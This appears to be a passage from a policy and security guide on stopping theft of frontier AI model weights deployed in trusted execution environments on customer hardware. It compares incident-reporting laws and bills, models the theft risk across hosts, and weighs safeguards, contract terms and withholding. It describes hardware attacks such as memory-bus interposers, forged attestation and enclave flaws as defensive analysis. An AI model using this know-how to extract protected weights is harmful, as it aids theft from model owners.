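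New York's RAISE Act, in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same condition. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives the developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A suspected theft of weights therefore doesn't trigger the deadline unless the developer also has reason to believe that the theft has led to death or injury. Both laws also have a 24-hour reporting duty for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it too applies to critical safety incidents, so a theft that only threatens lives isn't clearly covered.

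New York's earlier wording was broader. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered the theft of weights or unauthorized access to them if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The legislature replaced it in March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois has since adopted the same injury condition in SB 315, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

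The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closer to covering a suspected theft, although it applies only to companies that sign it. A signatory has five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody was hurt. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights or their transfer from secure storage, so reading them out of a TEE would probably count even if the host never sent them anywhere.

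The code also applies where signatories "suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between their model and the breach. This suspicion concerns the model's part in a breach, not whether a breach has happened. On a literal reading, an owner that knows only that its hosts had a flawed processor has nothing to report yet. But an owner that finds an unexplained key release has evidence of a breach and good reason to suspect that the weights were involved, so it should assume that the five days have started.

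The first report under the code includes the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations, which the company can base on the exposure window. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the remaining risk, so reporting can end while the stolen copy still exists.

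Two bills in the US Congress would go further. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, whether or not anyone is injured. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also cover attempted theft that the developer reasonably judges "had a credible prospect" of success, and evidence that weights "have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". "Materially compromised" might cover a weight key that sat in a readable TEE for months, although a vulnerable processor alone may not be evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

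| Text | Status | Stolen weights count if | Would a possible theft trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | The theft results in death or injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The theft results in death or injury | No, unless the developer reasonably believes that this has happened |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | The breach is serious | Not for a flaw alone; probably with specific evidence of a breach |
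| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Anyone gains unauthorized access | Unclear for a suspicion |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, June 2026 | There is evidence of theft or material compromise, or a credible attempt | Possibly |

Congress had passed neither by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were rewriting it to let more protective state laws stand.

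Hosts have even fewer duties under the state laws. California and New York place these duties on whoever trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. DWT notes that a company that only hosts or deploys someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under the New York act. A customer that finds an interposer in its server room therefore doesn't have to tell the state, and whether it has to tell the owner depends on its contract.

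### Developers' own safety frameworks

A developer may have promised more than the law requires. California and New York require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased model weights" and the response to critical safety incidents. Neither law defines "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers encrypted weights sent to a customer. The definition of an incident again requires injury, so a developer can meet both laws without promising anything about a suspected theft.

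A stricter promise is binding once the developer has published it. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The New York State Senate text caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, although DWT describes the fines as starting at $1 million. After a hardware disclosure, an owner should check whether its framework requires action on a known vulnerability, a suspected theft or only a confirmed theft, because a general commitment to protect weights doesn't specify this.

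### Telling people without being required to

In the worked example, a warning was worth giving at every estimate, so the lack of a legal duty to warn isn't enough reason to withhold one. A government agency may know of similar thefts elsewhere and can warn those who operate likely targets. Customers can add their own checks on the model's output. A flaw that exposes weights may also have exposed prompts processed on the same machine, so customers may have their own reporting duties under data-protection law.

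An owner can reasonably tell a government agency before telling the public, since a public statement could draw attention to hosts that haven't yet patched. The owner should ask how the agency will protect the report. New York exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but a voluntary report about something that doesn't meet the definition may not be exempt.

The wording of a notice needs care because both state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An owner usually can't know that no weights were stolen. Instead of claiming this, a better notice gives the dates of the exposure window, the number of affected machines and the evidence the owner examined, and states that a host could have read the key from memory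 without leaving a trace.

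## Setting the terms of the next release

An owner can do little about a copy that may already exist, but it can lower the risk to its next model. Before releasing any keys, the owner decides which weights to send, to which hosts, on which hardware and under which conditions.

### How the risk grows with the number of hosts

Suppose all the hosts use the same type of processor. During the model's working life, there is a probability *f* that a usable flaw appears in that processor. If it does, each of the *N* hosts has a probability *e* of using it to copy the weights. The chance of at least one copy is:

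```
P = f × (1 − (1 − e)^N)
```

The table uses *f* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.02. Both numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either of them.

| Hosts | Chance of a copy once the flaw exists | Overall chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 19% |
| 100 | 87% | 26% |
| 200 | 98% | 29% |

The number of hosts matters because a shared flaw gives all of them the opportunity to copy the weights at the same time, and one copy is enough to lose the model. The overall chance of loss can't rise above *f*, so it levels off near 30% as hosts are added. Cutting 200 hosts to 100 lowers it only from 29% to 26%, while using hardware half as likely to have a flaw would lower it to 15%. With ten hosts, halving any of the three numbers roughly halves the risk.

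The formula assumes that once the flaw exists, the hosts act independently, but real hosts may share a contractor or a data centre. *N* should count the parties with the necessary access, not the machines. If fifty servers are in five data centres, and only the five operators could use the flaw, *N* is 5 and the overall chance is about 3%. *N* can also be larger than the number of customers, because a thief with a forged attestation report doesn't have to be a customer.

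Using two types of processor makes a copy more likely. Take 100 hosts, half on Intel and half on AMD, and suppose each vendor's hardware independently has a 30% chance of a flaw:

```
all 100 on one type:     0.3 × (1 − 0.98^100)  ≈ 26%
50 on each of two types: 1 − (1 − 0.191)^2     ≈ 35%
```

The blogger elsiejang1 likewise writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A mix of host types helps keep part of the service running after a flaw is disclosed, but an owner that fears theft more than downtime should still prefer a single type.

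TEE.fail and DDRop are physical attacks that already work against current Intel servers and have no fix, so *f* is known to be 1 for any host that can open such a server. Against these attacks, the owner can reduce only *e* and *N*. With fifty hosts and *e* at 2%, the chance that the weights are copied is 64%. If guards and locked racks cut *e* to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%. These values of *e* are invented too, but they show why a machine's location can matter more than its patch level.

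### Which flaws each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | Host uses a software flaw | Someone fits an interposer at the host's site | Thief uses a stolen attestation key elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known machines in guarded buildings | No | Usually | No |
| Allow-list of chips | No | No | Yes, unless the key came from a listed chip |
| Inspection | No | Sometimes | No |
| Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | No | Stops DDRop's debug attack, but not its forged measurements | No |
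| Outbound limits | Only against an outside intruder | Only if someone other than the host enforces them | No |
| No sealed copies | Only if the flaw appears after the host stops serving | Only if the attack comes after the host stops serving | No |
| Patch deadlines | Yes, once a fix exists and the host installs it | No | No |
| Rehearsed freeze | Only for later releases | Only for later releases | Only for later releases |
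| Withholding the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Buildings and inspections

A guarded building protects the weights only if the guards don't work for the party the model's owner suspects. When a customer runs the model in its own server room, its guards keep out burglars but let in the customer's administrators. The owner gets more protection by placing the machines with an independent data centre operator, so that the customer can use the service but can't open the servers.

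Even then, technicians and contractors with rack access could fit an interposer. SecurityWeek reports that someone could also tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. The owner should know who bought the modules and who handled them in transit, and should require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server.

A data centre's ordinary security certificate may not cover emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough control of them outside classified sites. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* calls physical security the foundation of all other protections at Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale, and takes its construction rules from the stricter ones for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. Which rules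 apply depends on whether the owner fears only theft of weights and keys, or sabotage as well. Few customers' server rooms are likely to meet either set.

Inspection can catch an interposer that has been left in place. Apple takes X-ray and optical images of the circuit boards in its Private Cloud Compute servers during manufacture, then images a sample of them again after deployment and compares the two sets. A model owner could ask a host for the same checks. But an inspection that the host expects is of little use, because the host can remove the interposer first, and an unannounced inspection requires access that the host has to grant in the contract.

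A better defence would be a case that erases its secrets when someone opens it. Rob Stubbs, commenting under Schneier's post on TEE.fail, says protecting a whole system against physical threats would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules. Soldering the memory to the board would also make an interposer harder to fit, but another commenter points out that a remote party has no reasonable way to verify that it is soldered.

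None of this stops software attacks from the host, because the operator's own staff could launch them from outside the guarded building.

### Lists of approved chips

With an allow-list, the broker releases the weight key only to platforms whose identifiers the owner has recorded in advance. This is the most useful safeguard against stolen attestation keys. Meta claims similar protection for its AI service in WhatsApp. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Meta says its protections would block TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that TEE.fail could still extract secrets.

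The owner should record each machine's identifier when it arrives at the guarded site, and insist on new processors from a known supplier, not second-hand ones. It also has to remove the identifiers of machines that a host retires or sells. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a related danger with software, which they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". If the owner retires a flawed program without revoking its access to the keys, an attacker can run the old program, exploit it and decrypt the weights. The broker therefore needs current lists of chips and approved programs.

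An allow-list does not prevent attacks run on the listed hosts themselves. A customer that fits DDRop to its own listed server can forge an attestation report there, and the report will contain the correct identifier.

### Settings and outbound traffic

The host configures the machine, so an owner that requires Intel's cryptographic integrity mode should first establish how its broker can verify the mode remotely. The owner can also set release conditions that address a particular flaw. StackWarp, for instance, requires the attacker's program to run alongside the victim on the same processor core. One of StackWarp's discoverers advises operators, in The Hacker News, to consider temporarily disabling hyper-threading for confidential virtual machines with high integrity requirements. An owner could require this of machines that don't have the fix yet before releasing weights to them.

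Limits on outbound traffic use the difference in size between a model and its answers. Suppose a service sends 1,000 users 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second each, at about 4 bytes per token:

```
needed for answers:          1,000 × 100 × 4 bytes/s = 400 kB/s = 3.2 Mbit/s
1 TB through a 10 Mbit/s cap: 8 × 10^12 / 10^7        = 800,000 s ≈ 9 days
```

A fixed cap also avoids a problem the Foundation for American Innovation raises: monitoring techniques from ordinary corporate networks may not keep up with the data rates of AI systems. The cap only has to make a terabyte take long enough to transfer for someone to notice, so it doesn't need to recognise stolen weights among other traffic.

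An outside intruder can get the weight key through any cap in an instant, but also needs the encrypted files. If those files exist only at the host's site, the intruder still has to move a terabyte through the cap. Putting them on a public download server as well makes the cap nearly useless, and it is an easy mistake to make because even Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for the encrypted files.

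The owner should also limit what can leave the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the program inside has a single predefined channel to the host, and they list an overly permissive set of allowed destinations among the risks. Limiting what can leave helps when someone finds a bug in the serving software, but not when a hardware flaw lets the host read the TEE's memory directly.

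### What to put in the contract

A contract can require things that attestation can't verify, but it works only on hosts that intend to comply or expect to get caught.

The contract should forbid saving the weight key to disk, even in sealed form, and the owner's software should never write it there. Every restart then needs the broker, so the owner has to keep it reliable enough that an outage doesn't interrupt customers' service.

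**Patch deadlines.** A deadline that starts at public disclosure can leave hosts unpatched for months after a fix is available. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD's fixes were out by 15 December, four months before its advisory. A host required to install every firmware update within 30 days of its release would have had the fix by mid-January, three months before the public knew about the flaw, provided the server's manufacturer passed the update on at once. StackWarp followed the same pattern, with microcode updates in July and October 2025 and disclosure in January 2026.

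Sometimes a flaw becomes public before hosts can get the full fix. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), published on 13 November, covers two software attacks on AMD servers. AMD dates its security firmware for Mior and its microcode for Skyfall to 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the wider platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A contract that required a BIOS update within two weeks of disclosure would put honest hosts in breach for not installing an update they couldn't yet get.

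It seems best to set the host's update deadline separately from the date when the owner may stop releasing keys. The host has to install each update within a fixed time after the manufacturer offers it. The owner may stop releasing keys from the day a flaw is disclosed, whether or not the host is at fault. The contract should state what the customer gets in the meantime.

The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. The owner should settle refunds for a freeze in advance, because arguing about them on the day a flaw is disclosed would delay its response. It could agree to waive the fees and serve the customer from its own data centre until the host recovers.

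The owner should then practise every few months by picking one host, closing the broker to it, asking it to stop the model, and timing each step. This could reveal that an administrator has left the company, or that a customer's business stops without the model. Rehearsals shorten the time during which more machines receive the key, though they don't make a flaw less likely.

**Access and notice.** The host should record who opens the servers, allow unannounced inspections, and report any device it finds on the memory bus. The contract can also require the host to warn the owner if the authorities demand access, though a court may forbid such a warning. This matters for exports because US policy encourages companies to build AI data centres in partner countries, where, as elsiejang1 points out, local employees or operators might have to cooperate with their state's intelligence services.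 A penalty clause can't override a legal order, so the owner must consider the host's country before signing.

### Whether to release at all

Vendors argue that key release keeps the owner in control. NVIDIA describes attestation as the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable", because a machine gets the key only after proving that it is running the approved image on approved hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* makes the stronger claim that model and data "are never exposed to the host infrastructure".

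The evidence for this is mainly the design itself, which works as described as long as the hardware is sound. A draft report from NIST, the US standards agency, also describes the technology as an effective way to protect the data that AI workloads use in the cloud. That is some support, but protecting a bank's data from malware in a large cloud is easier than hiding weights from the company that owns the server. Vendors can also point out that nobody has found these attacks in real use, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance because a passive interposer may leave no trace, and the results of 2025 and 2026 are incompatible with the word "never".

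Several laboratories and researchers treat the TEE as one layer of security among others. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, calls confidential computing "a promising technology that can be used as part of a security system". elsiejang1 reports that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, and that the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework included confidential computing on its own chips at its highest security level. These companies have mostly discussed machines in their own or their cloud providers' data centres, so their support doesn't necessarily extend to a customer's server room.

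This position relies on expert judgement and the record of attacks. According to elsiejang1, the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would improve weight security. The attacks show why it shouldn't be the only protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". Confidential computing falls short of that aim when an interposer built from $159 of parts can open a model worth millions. Other layers of security have to make up the difference, and on a customer's own premises the customer controls most of them.

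Others would keep the most important weights in purpose-built secure facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only, and recommends mathematical proofs of correctness for the most critical components. RAND says owners could build such sites today with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

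*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for Security Level 5, which it defines as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a wider effort with over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and chip providers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues for a national programme to reach that level.

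Their case rests on what capable states could do, not on a known theft of frontier weights from a TEE. That is a reasonable basis for planning, since a competent state wouldn't announce a successful theft. But it justifies the expense only for models that such states would badly want or that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It isn't a reason for a company to refuse to ship an ordinary model meant for business use.

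### Which weights to hold back

RAND's 2024 report bases its security recommendations on capability, reserving SL4 and SL5 for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. At those levels it recommends a physically protected TEE that keeps its own keys, and signed, audited code that can output only the model's answers. elsiejang1 notes that RAND already considered GPUs of the time to lack this physical protection. The interposer attacks have since shown that the processors beside them lack it too. A model that needs SL4 therefore shouldn't go to a customer's premises on current hardware.

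For owners citing RAND, its reports on weight security are a better guide than *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page of general guidance. That page repeats a claim by the digital asset custodian Vaultody that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The interposer attacks contradict that claim.

Besides the weights, a release can expose the model's architecture, and perhaps the methods that make it run efficiently, to anyone who reads the TEE's memory. A competitor could use both in its own models. A 2026 report from RAND applies the same five-level approach to such algorithmic insights and finds them harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across an organisation.

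For models below RAND's top levels, the owner can compare the profit from a release with the expected loss. Take an invented owner with fifty hosts in guarded buildings, so that software flaws are the main concern and the chance of a copy is 19%:

| | Older model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the release | $60 million | $150 million |
| Commercial loss if someone copies it | $50 million | $200 million |
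| Expected damage to others if someone copies it | $10 million | $1,000 million |
| Loss × 19% | $11 million | $228 million |
| Decision | Release | Withhold |

The newest model would look worth releasing if the owner counted only its own loss, since 19% of $200 million is $38 million. The damage to others changes the answer, so someone who isn't responsible for sales should estimate it.

Withholding the weights is the only safeguard that works against every kind of flaw, including those nobody has found yet. The owner loses some customers, but those with sensitive data could still use the newest model over the network, in a data centre the owner guards, with confidential computing protecting their prompts. The owner could offer the weights once open models match the withheld model's dangerous capabilities.
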